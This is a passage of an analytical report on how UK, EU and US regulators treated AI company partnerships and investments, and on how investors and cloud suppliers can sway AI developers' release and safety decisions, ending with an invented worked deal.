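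Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. Officials found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct, the details of which the CMA redacted, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it had exchanged its exclusivity over most new capacity for a right of first refusal. It also let OpenAI obtain extra capacity from others, mainly for research and training, which made the Stargate data centre venture possible. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API. The CMA concluded that OpenAI now relied less on Microsoft, but Microsoft could still exert a high degree of influence through compute.

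**Intellectual property.** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contract required consent for certain commercial activities. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the other company apparently used OpenAI's API to build its product anyway. Apple approached OpenAI that year about putting ChatGPT features on its devices, and Microsoft eventually seemed content with a deal. The CMA removed the details of a third plan, which OpenAI dropped in late 2024. It is hard to tell from the published text whether Microsoft blocked anything outright.

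Overall, the CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims, but could not determine those plans. OpenAI had found other sources of compute, brought in new investors and pursued deals that did not suit Microsoft. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?*, a law firm's analysis of the decision, suggests that such concrete examples of independence will be important evidence in future cases. The compute example is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, though, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to buy elsewhere.

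The CMA assessed the partnership "in its current form" and gave particular weight to the new compute terms. It did not decide whether Microsoft had de facto control at an earlier point, such as early 2024. Macfarlanes raises the possibility that the companies changed some terms in response to the review. They had more than a year to do so. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that officials invited comments in December 2023 but launched the formal inquiry only on 4 March 2025, a day before they closed it. The statutory limit of 40 working days applies only to the formal stage.

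### The other four UK decisions

The CMA published its other decisions during the same 15 months. Three were about a cloud provider's partnership with a developer, and one was about a licence combined with hiring.

| Deal and date of decision | What the CMA examined | Merger situation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | €15 million of convertible bonds, a compute commitment, distribution on Azure, possible joint research | No | No material influence |
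| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | Hiring of almost all the staff, a non-exclusive licence, several side agreements | Yes, but cleared | Part of Inflection's business had moved to Microsoft |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | $4 billion of convertible notes, compute, distribution, a model licence, consultation rights | No | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined UK share were too small |
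| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Non-voting shares, convertible notes, compute, distribution, consultation rights | No | No material influence |

**Mistral.** The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) is the simplest of the five decisions and states the test for supply contracts best. A compute or distribution contract can give the supplier material influence if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can affect the developer's commercial policy. Warning signs include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that restrict how it sells its technology. Microsoft's contract had neither effect. Mistral bought most of its compute elsewhere, sold its models on other platforms and could make decisions without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft's bonds would have converted into less than 1 percent of the company.

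A supplier can meet this test without owning any shares, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*. But in these five cases, the CMA never found material influence from a supply contract alone. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from its investment and the companies' close working relationship as well as from compute.

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, but confirmed that Amazon's rights to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues could contribute to such a finding. The case failed because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and officials found no product or service for which the two companies had a 25 percent share.

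That obstacle has probably gone. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and even 1 percent of that from British customers would be $170 million. If a new deal increased Amazon's rights, the CMA might have to answer the question it left open in 2024.

The CMA removed one of Amazon's rights from its full decision but included it in the separate published summary, which is a reason to read every version. Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon had time to make a counteroffer. This might make other bidders less willing to spend time on an offer.

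**Google.** The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the most detailed reasoning on consultation rights. Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal. The FTC study withheld which cloud providers could consult with their partners' managers, but the two UK decisions confirm that both Amazon and Google could.

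Officials gave several reasons why this did not amount to material influence. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Internal documents showed no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. The companies had a lot of contact, but it was mostly technical work on the compute and distribution agreements. Anthropic had also arranged its supply so that it did not depend on one company, although the CMA noted that a non-exclusive supplier can still have material influence.

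The argument about other investors is convincing only when those investors want different things. Amazon and Google compete to sell cloud services, but both benefit if Anthropic releases models quickly and uses more compute. On those subjects, two investors with the same right to be heard might reinforce each other.

### Why Inflection's licence and hiring counted as a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, the developer of a chatbot called Pi, including two of its co-founders. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) puts the deal at $650 million. Microsoft bought no controlling stake, and Inflection kept its name, its technology and Pi.

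Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", the inputs any company might buy to expand. It said that each employee had chosen individually whether to accept its offer, that the licence was meant to protect them from being sued for using what they knew, and that Inflection could still license its technology to anyone.

In the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), officials rejected this argument in steps:

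1. An enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them. It does not have to be a legal entity.
2. AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it, so the development team is the core of such a business. Acquiring the team and its know-how could be enough without any other asset.
3. Microsoft gained more than it could have by hiring the same number of engineers on the open market. It got a team with shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and the licence let that team carry on.
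4. The team continued at least part of Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft. That part of the business had therefore come under Microsoft's control.

The individual job offers did not change the result. Microsoft made them only after securing the promise not to sue, and the economic outcome was that the core team moved.

The deal also had to meet one of the size tests. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA looked at UK web visits to chatbots. It counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That gave Microsoft and Inflection a combined share of 60 to 70 percent, of which Inflection contributed at most 5 percentage points. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI thus made it easier for the CMA to review the Inflection deal. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors did not regard it as a serious threat.

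The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported in January 2026 that the share test had since become narrower, because the products officials choose must now be relevant to the competition concern. Inflection would probably still have met the test, since the concern in that case was about chatbots.

### The European Commission and the US agencies

The European Commission began looking at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2024 and soon added the Mistral deal to a wider review of AI partnerships, the Associated Press (2024) reported. By May it saw no need for a formal merger investigation of the OpenAI partnership, because the deal fell short of a takeover, according to Fortune (2024). This is consistent with the CMA's view, because EU merger law requires "decisive influence", which is closer to de facto control than to material influence. The Commission could therefore accept that Microsoft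 had a lot of influence and still have no merger to review.

American agencies have recently paid more attention to licence-and-hire deals. Large acquisitions normally require advance notice to the government, but a non-exclusive licence and job offers may not. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) notes that hiring often comes with technology licences, access to data or other commercial agreements. The FTC may have to assess these together to see what the buyer obtained. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that officials are also concerned that a deal can weaken a young competitor even if nobody buys it.

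The most important current case concerns Nvidia, which agreed in December 2025 to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, and to hire several of its executives, including its founder. Soon afterwards, the Justice Department began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, the New York Times reported in September 2026. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put it at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia.

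Nvidia can point out that the licence is non-exclusive and that Groq still exists. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* argues that officials would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though it was not one on paper. The CMA did roughly that with Inflection, but it applied the UK definition of a merger, which does not bind American courts. The article also describes a similar Nvidia deal with the AI developer Poolside, in which Nvidia paid $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 people. Several such deals may make it harder to present each one as ordinary recruitment.

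### The charge that the CMA had been "defanged"

The campaign group Foxglove said the OpenAI decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged". It pointed to the British government's call for regulators to help economic growth, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* reports, citing the BBC. The CMA replied that it had decided only whether it had jurisdiction. Joel Bamford, its head of mergers, warned against reading the decision as a clean bill of health for the partnership, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The decision includes the same caution, and officials did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition.

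The published reasoning gives only limited support to Foxglove's charge. Macfarlanes thinks the facts supported the result, but adds that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious merger review while the government was focused on growth. Later events also fit the finding fairly well. OpenAI ended Microsoft's right of first refusal and then its exclusive licence, which would be surprising if Microsoft determined OpenAI's policy. But OpenAI had to give Microsoft something valuable each time, as one would expect if Microsoft had a high degree of influence.

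A stronger criticism is that a partner can keep a great deal of influence for years without any authority examining its effects. Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI when OpenAI was too small in the UK to attract attention. By the time the partnership mattered, the CMA could act only if Microsoft's control had increased, and the companies could then loosen their terms before the formal decision.

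The CMA can also designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then regulate its conduct without having to find that a merger took place. Macfarlanes thought that, in the near term, designation was more likely for cloud services than for AI models.

### Which findings carry over to investment screening

The UK decisions are most useful for interpreting the NSI Act, which takes the concept of material influence from merger law. But under that Act officials assess national security rather than competition, and CFIUS uses different definitions.

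| CMA finding | Under the NSI Act | Under the CFIUS rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one compute supplier can give material influence | Carries over well | Dependence alone is not one of the listed rights |
| Google's consultation rights did not give it material influence | A useful precedent for a similar investor | Does not carry over, because input into certain decisions can be enough |
| Microsoft did not have de facto control of OpenAI | Matters little, because material influence is enough | Helps only in part, because power over particular important matters can amount to control |
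| Anthropic's UK turnover was too small | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Inflection's team and know-how were an enterprise | Seldom needed, because a licence can itself count as acquiring an asset | At most a helpful comparison when deciding whether a deal transfers a US business |

The CMA and CFIUS differ most in how they treat vetoes. The CMA treats a right to veto proposals as a typical sign of influence, but it requires the power to determine policy before it finds control. Under the CFIUS regulations, vetoes over enough important matters can amount to control, even for an investor with 9 percent, as one of the regulations' examples shows. So an investor can't assume that CFIUS would agree with a CMA finding that it lacks control.

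The three systems also treat technical contact differently. The CMA treated the frequent technical exchanges between Google and Anthropic as a sign that Google was not steering Anthropic's commercial policy. CFIUS might focus on the same exchanges if the supplier were foreign and held a small stake, because they could reveal how to build a critical technology. UK officials could have a similar concern under the NSI Act if the contract gave the supplier a right to use what its engineers learned.

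## Judging whether a right reaches model development and safety decisions

A deal can clear investment screening and merger control and still give an outsider a say in how a developer makes its models safe. Conversely, an observer seat can bring a deal before CFIUS without ever affecting a model. Finding out whether a right affects safety therefore requires testing it against specific decisions, one at a time.

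### Four questions for each decision

1. Does the outsider learn of the decision before the developer makes it?
2. Can the outsider block the decision, or require it?
3. Can the outsider change its timing?
4. Can the outsider impose a cost large enough to change the developer's mind?

The decisions that matter most for safety are what to train, when to release, which safeguards to keep and whether to pause. A right may greatly affect one of these decisions and have no effect on another. The examples in the table are invented.

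| Decision | Learns of it first | Blocks or requires it | Changes its timing | Makes it costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | A supplier gets the chip order for a training run months ahead | A cloud provider may refuse capacity for models above a certain size | The provider delivers the chips late | An investor pays its next instalment only if the new model beats a rival's |
| When to release | A partner receives the model for testing | An investor must approve each launch | The launch waits until the partner's cloud is ready | An investor withholds money if sales miss a target |
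| Which safeguards to keep | A partner sees the safety test results | A marketplace requires filters on every model it sells | A partner must finish its own review before a filter changes | A large customer leaves over a restriction |
| Whether to pause | A board observer hears the directors discuss it | An investor may veto a change in the company's main business | A lender agrees to a pause of three months only | Minimum payments for compute continue during the pause |

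Early knowledge has little effect by itself, but it gives an outsider time to use its other rights. A veto favours the status quo. If an investor must approve each launch, its veto can only slow releases down, but if the developer needs its consent to stop selling a product, the veto can keep a risky model on the market.

The fourth question requires estimating an expected cost. Suppose a developer wants two more months to test a model and would give up as much as $2 billion for them. A supplier that opposes the delay could end a lease, which would cost the developer $10 billion. If the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of that, the expected cost is $1 billion and it keeps testing. At 30 percent, the expected cost rises to $3 billion and it probably releases the model. How likely the developer thinks it is to lose the lease therefore matters as much as the size of the loss.

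The evidence on real decisions varies a lot in quality, so each item below has a grade. "Documented" means a record from the time or a company's own statement supports it. "Testified" means someone said it under oath. "Reported" means it rests on journalists' accounts, often from unnamed sources. Even a documented conversation may not have changed the decision that followed.

### Microsoft and Sam Altman's return

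The richest source on an investor's influence over a developer is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and cautions that Musk's side chose the latest exhibits to support his case, so they probably overstate Microsoft's role.

In November 2023, Microsoft couldn't block the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman and had no useful notice of it. Mira Murati, whom the board had picked as interim chief executive, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman.

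Microsoft could make Sam Altman's dismissal very damaging for OpenAI. Documents show that by Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file the papers on Monday morning. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft put the cost of taking in OpenAI's team at about $25 billion. Many employees were already threatening to resign, and Microsoft's offer meant they could leave together. If the directors had stood firm, they might have kept control of a company with few staff.

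Nadella also wanted changes in how OpenAI was run. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, quoted him as saying that "surprises are bad". The next day Altman asked Microsoft's executives by text message what they thought of possible directors. An unredacted copy of the messages, described in a later GeekWire article, includes the names:

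- Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. His chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also opposed Greene but had himself suggested Gordon. Neither candidate joined the board.
- Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. She joined later.
- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, "too risky". Summers joined anyway.

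Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. The board was formally free to do so, but the old directors were negotiating with a chief executive whose staff had an offer from Microsoft, so ignoring Microsoft's views would have been risky. In a statement that Microsoft (2023) published that night, Altman gave some of the credit for his return to "satya's support". The UK competition authority's view that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events fits this record well.

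The connection to safety is less direct. Former directors testified that they removed Altman over concerns about his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. None of these reasons involved a launch that Microsoft wanted and the board opposed. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

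The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Microsoft therefore had some influence over who would judge later safety questions. Campbell also testified that she learned in late 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team, but no public evidence connects that decision to Microsoft.

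The verdict does not settle any of these questions, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The jurors therefore never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties as a charity, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

### A merger veto and OpenAI's promise to stop competing

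An ordinary investor protection can apply to a decision to pause. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The aim was to avoid a race that left neither side time for safety work.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was then a senior researcher at OpenAI. Before Microsoft first invested in 2019, he gave Altman a list of safety demands, with preserving this promise at the top. As the deal was closing, he discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", he recalled in a New Yorker article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei says Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, but Altman says he doesn't remember this.

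The argument between the two men is only reported, but an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, documents the veto. The memo lists mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure as "Major Decisions", which needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. The same right later gave Microsoft its leverage over the 2025 restructuring.

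Amodei's 80 percent figure seems too high, because OpenAI could have stopped competing and lent its staff to another project without a merger. But it would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with that project. There is no public sign that OpenAI considered such a merger or that Microsoft refused one. A reader who searched the 2019 contract only for words like "safety" or "release" would have missed the clause requiring Microsoft's consent.

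### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft also had a formal part in OpenAI's release decisions. In its October 2023 statement for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board the two companies had set up in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. Staff documented in detail the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them. The board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of each product it built on a model.

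The board's existence is documented, and it clearly gave Microsoft early knowledge of new models. The statement doesn't say how many votes each company had or whether one could overrule the other, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could block an OpenAI release. The board might have let OpenAI's researchers question Microsoft's product plans and let Microsoft's staff ask OpenAI for more tests.

In the best-known failure of the process, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval, according to the New Yorker. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and that Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 but later confirmed it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said, "It just was kind of completely ignored". Altman briefed OpenAI's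 directors for many hours without mentioning the test, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard of it from an employee as she left the meeting.

In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company's chat tests in India had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models". Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could have added GPT-4 to tests that were already running. The grade is "reported", but Microsoft later confirmed the central fact, so it is better supported than most in that category. The evidence that OpenAI advised against the test is weaker.

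This is the clearest known case of a partner bypassing a safety process, but Microsoft did not make OpenAI change a decision. It already had the model and decided on its own to release it to users. So another question comes before the four, which is whether the outsider can act without the developer. If it can, as a partner that holds the weights can, the developer's safety decisions may not cover every release of its model.

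Something similar reportedly happened with the public launch of the new Bing. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to the search engine because reducing inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023).

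OpenAI's leaders also put pressure on safety reviews without any known push from an investor. Futurism's *Under Oath* recounts Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety board. In 2024 Sun Journal carried a report that staff had squeezed the safety tests of another model, GPT-4o, into a week to meet a launch date. Three unnamed people said OpenAI's leaders had set the date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

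### Who can halt a release

A safety and security committee of the nonprofit foundation that oversees OpenAI has the formal power to halt releases of new models, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, a news analysis of the October 2025 restructuring. At the restructuring, Microsoft owned 27 percent of the company and the foundation owned 26 percent, but Microsoft had less power over the board because the foundation appoints and removes the company's directors.

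No investor is publicly known to have a right to overrule the committee. An investor that wanted to change the committee's members would have to persuade the foundation's directors. Microsoft helped shape the foundation's board once, during the November 2023 crisis, by offering jobs to the staff, but it had no contractual right to choose directors.

The committee's power has other limits:

- **Knowledge.** The committee can't halt a launch it doesn't know about. McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology.
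- **Scope.** A power over releases doesn't obviously cover what OpenAI trains or how it uses a model internally.
- **Money.** The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. A halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost it $13 billion, money it could otherwise spend on its charitable work.
- **Microsoft's licence.** Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The public terms don't make clear whether a halt would also stop Microsoft from releasing a product built on the model.

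The New Yorker found that all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. This overlap makes the first limit less serious, because these directors should hear about launches sooner than directors of a separate charity would. It makes the third limit more serious, because they also have to answer for the company's results.

Anthropic leaves release decisions to its managers. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, staff wrote reports on what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to proceed. They had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, before acting on it. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so anyone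 assessing a deal will need the current text.

That process gave investors no role, and Amazon and Google can't vote out the people who decide because their stock is non-voting. The main protection against outside pressure on a particular release is therefore the judgement of Anthropic's own managers, who also have to pay its suppliers. The directors could replace a chief executive who yielded too easily, but probably only after the release.

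Neither company's process determines whether it would pause. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company won't slow down unilaterally, because Anthropic thinks most measures of that kind work only if the whole industry adopts them. He also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep going even without pressure from suppliers or investors.

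### When delay costs money

An investor with no interest in safety can still make a developer hurry. Suppose an investor will pay a developer $10 billion if it reaches a sales target by the end of June. The developer needs a new model to reach the target, and its safety team asks for eight more weeks of testing. The delay would cost $500 million in sales, which the developer might accept. But the developer would also miss the target and lose the $10 billion, so the delay would cost $10.5 billion in total. The effect depends mostly on how close the developer is to the target. If sales were far above or hopelessly below it, the investor's money would make no difference to the decision.

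OpenAI was in a position like this in 2022. According to Murati's notes from the time, the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue, and Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify Microsoft's next investment, possibly as much as $10 billion. In her deposition, Murati confirmed that Altman had told her the target was important for continued funding. In response to the target, OpenAI hired more sales and marketing staff and expanded its business with corporate customers.

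This is the best evidence that an investor's condition changed what a developer worked on. It comes from testimony and is supported by notes written at the time, although Murati heard about Microsoft's condition through Altman, who had his own reasons to push for sales. The money at stake was up to a hundred times the target. However, no public evidence connects the target to a shortened test or a weakened safeguard. Google's revenue targets for Anthropic could create the same kind of incentive on a much larger scale.

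Microsoft also had a documented chance to comment on a launch date, but OpenAI had already chosen roughly when to launch. In January 2023 Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was best. The paid version came out on 1 February, slightly later than planned because of legal issues.

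Fixed compute bills put steadier pressure on a developer, and the effect depends on the developer's reserves. If a three-month delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales, it would lose about $1.7 billion at its third-quarter rate, less than 1 percent of the roughly $236 billion it had after its share sale. A developer that needed each month's sales to pay the next month's compute bill might be unable to wait three months, even with an identical supply contract.

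Scarce compute can also limit safety research. In 2023 OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 percent, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for products that made money, which OpenAI disputes. No one has suggested that Microsoft asked for this, but a developer with too few chips and a revenue target can make such a choice on its own.

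### Suppliers that ask for more safety

A supplier may also want a developer to be more careful. A cloud provider that sells a model to banks and hospitals will lose customers if the model misbehaves, and it may itself be sued. Microsoft has acted on this incentive. It said in its statement for the 2023 summit that it had switched on its own content filters by default when customers ran Meta's Llama 2 on its cloud (Microsoft, 2023). Meta had released the weights for anyone to download, so Microsoft didn't need Meta's agreement.

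Filters like these protect only the customers of one cloud. To change the model itself, a supplier would need a right over the developer's training or releases, or enough leverage to pressure the developer into changing it. Musk has said that SpaceX could reclaim compute from Anthropic over harm to humanity. This is the strongest public claim to such leverage, but no published contract supports it.

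Governments could give cloud providers a safety role by law. Heim and colleagues propose four tasks for them: securing models against theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They compare the providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Under their proposal, a developer with its own data centres would face the same rules, so it couldn't avoid them by supplying its own compute.

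Heim and colleagues argue that a provider today could probably use billing records and basic data on how the hardware is running to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and to estimate how much compute the run used. That could be enough to enforce a rule that developers must report training runs above a certain size. The provider couldn't verify what data went into the model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope new techniques will let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their code and data.

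On the four questions, the proposal would give a provider early knowledge of what a developer trains and the power to block it. The main objection is that the largest providers both invest in AI developers and compete with them. A provider might report a rival's training run more readily than one by a company it partly owns. This matters less if officials decide who has broken a rule and the provider only carries out the decision. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns but expect the effect to be limited, because their proposal covers only the very largest workloads.

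They based the American part of their plan on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The technical argument doesn't depend on the order, but a provider that cut off a customer in the United States today would normally rely on its contract with that customer.

### The Defense Department's demand

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, an Anthropic customer, openly pressed the company to let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The department owned no shares in Anthropic and had no seat on its board. Its leverage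 was the kind covered by the fourth question, the ability to penalize Anthropic for keeping the restrictions. No supplier or investor is publicly known to have made a comparable demand of a developer and penalized it for refusing.

### Is dependence control?

Some people would say that a developer's dependence on its suppliers effectively gives them control. OpenAI's nonprofit board had every formal power in November 2023, and McCauley testified that she had understood the structure as designed "to resist pressure from investors". Yet the board's most important decision, to remove the chief executive, lasted less than a week. A board that can't keep a chief executive out is unlikely to stop a launch that he, the staff and the largest investor all want.

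On this view, a dependent developer drops plans without being told to if its backers would dislike them, which would explain why nobody can find an order from Microsoft to shorten a safety test. The UK competition authority made a related point, quoted by Macfarlanes, that Microsoft's compute "may impact OpenAI’s incentives to act independently". Adding partners doesn't solve the problem if all of them gain from faster releases and greater use of compute.

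The opposing view is that unused rights held by competing minority partners are not control. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but got only 10 to 15 minutes' warning that OpenAI's chief executive was about to be removed. It then had to accept an OpenAI director whom Microsoft's president thought too risky. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported that Nadella told jurors the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to technology but no operational control. He was defending his company, but OpenAI's later deals with Microsoft's competitors support his testimony.

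Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. According to another GeekWire report from the trial, Nadella described the partnership as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", for which Microsoft had diverted scarce chips from its own AI teams. A supplier in that position can't easily threaten to withdraw. And if control means any pressure that a company takes into account, the term is too broad to help anyone decide which contracts to worry about. By that definition, OpenAI's staff controlled the company in 2023 at least as much as Microsoft did, and every developer is controlled by its competitors too.

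Under both positions, investors would rarely give orders, so the absence of orders doesn't favor either one. The positions differ on what should happen when a developer's dependence changes. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's compute in January 2025 and again that October. If dependence had been shortening OpenAI's safety tests, we would expect them to have lengthened afterwards, or at least to have shrunk more slowly than those of developers whose dependence hadn't changed. The comparison with other developers matters because growing competition could have shortened everyone's tests in the same period. No such comparison appears to have been published.

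Internal records could resolve more of the uncertainty. The most useful would be a developer's release plans from before and after it spoke to its partner, with the reasons for any change.

| Episode | Grade | What the partner affected | Records that would help settle its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors, 2023 | Documented, with motives testified | Probably who oversees OpenAI | The old board's reasons for rejecting each candidate |
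| Merger veto, 2019 | Documented | Part of OpenAI's promise to stop competing | Any discussion of joining another project |
| Revenue target, 2022 | Testified, with notes from the time | Sales staff and products | OpenAI's plans from before the target |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Reported, and later confirmed by Microsoft | The release of its own product | The joint board's voting rules and minutes |
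| Shortened GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Reported | Nothing known | Messages about how OpenAI chose the date |

The argument that dependence amounts to control is strongest on who governs a developer and what it sells. It is much weaker on individual safety decisions, where the known failures came from OpenAI's own leaders or from a partner that already had the model. Where a partner has its own copy, a reviewer should check whether the licence requires it to follow the developer's safety process. Where the risk comes from the developer's own leaders, the reviewer should check whether anyone who can halt a release hears about it in time, and whether a missed target would make halting it too expensive.

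## A worked deal, and the terms that limit outside influence

The following deal is invented, with round numbers that make each step easy to check. An American AI developer with a research subsidiary in London needs money and compute. An investor that also runs a cloud business offers both on these terms:

- The investor pays $10 billion for notes. They will convert into non-voting shares at the developer's next funding round, at a fixed valuation of $125 billion.
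- The developer must spend $8 billion on the investor's cloud over four years.
- The investor supplies 600 of the 1,000 megawatts of capacity the developer uses, and may end supply on 90 days' notice.
- The investor gets a board observer and a technical briefing every quarter.
- On the day each new model launches, the investor receives a copy to run on its own cloud for its own customers.

### The sums

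The notes will convert into an 8 percent stake in the developer, since $10 billion is 8 percent of $125 billion. This assumes that the valuation includes the new money. If it doesn't, the stake is $10 billion out of $135 billion, or 7.4 percent.

The developer has promised to return $8 billion of the $10 billion as cloud payments, an average of $2 billion a year. That leaves $2 billion for everything else, including salaries and other suppliers. But the $8 billion is only a minimum, and renting 600 megawatts could easily cost more. At $2.5 billion a year, the developer would return the whole investment in four years.

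The investor supplies 60 percent of the developer's capacity. Suppose the developer uses 500 megawatts to serve customers and 500 to train models and do research. If the investor left, the developer would have 400 megawatts. Even if it stopped all training and research, including its safety research, it could serve only four-fifths of its customers' demand.

The two sides' commitments are also very unequal, since the developer is bound for four years and the investor for 90 days. If the investor gave notice on the first day, it would have supplied about $0.5 billion of compute by the time it left. The contract needs to release the developer from the remaining $7.5 billion if that happens.

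### Four versions under US and UK law

The results below depend on some assumptions about the developer. Its chatbot holds health information on more than a million Americans, which makes the developer a TID US business. It makes no export-controlled technology, and no export control applied to model weights when the parties signed. Its London team works on image recognition, which is on the UK's list of sensitive AI work.

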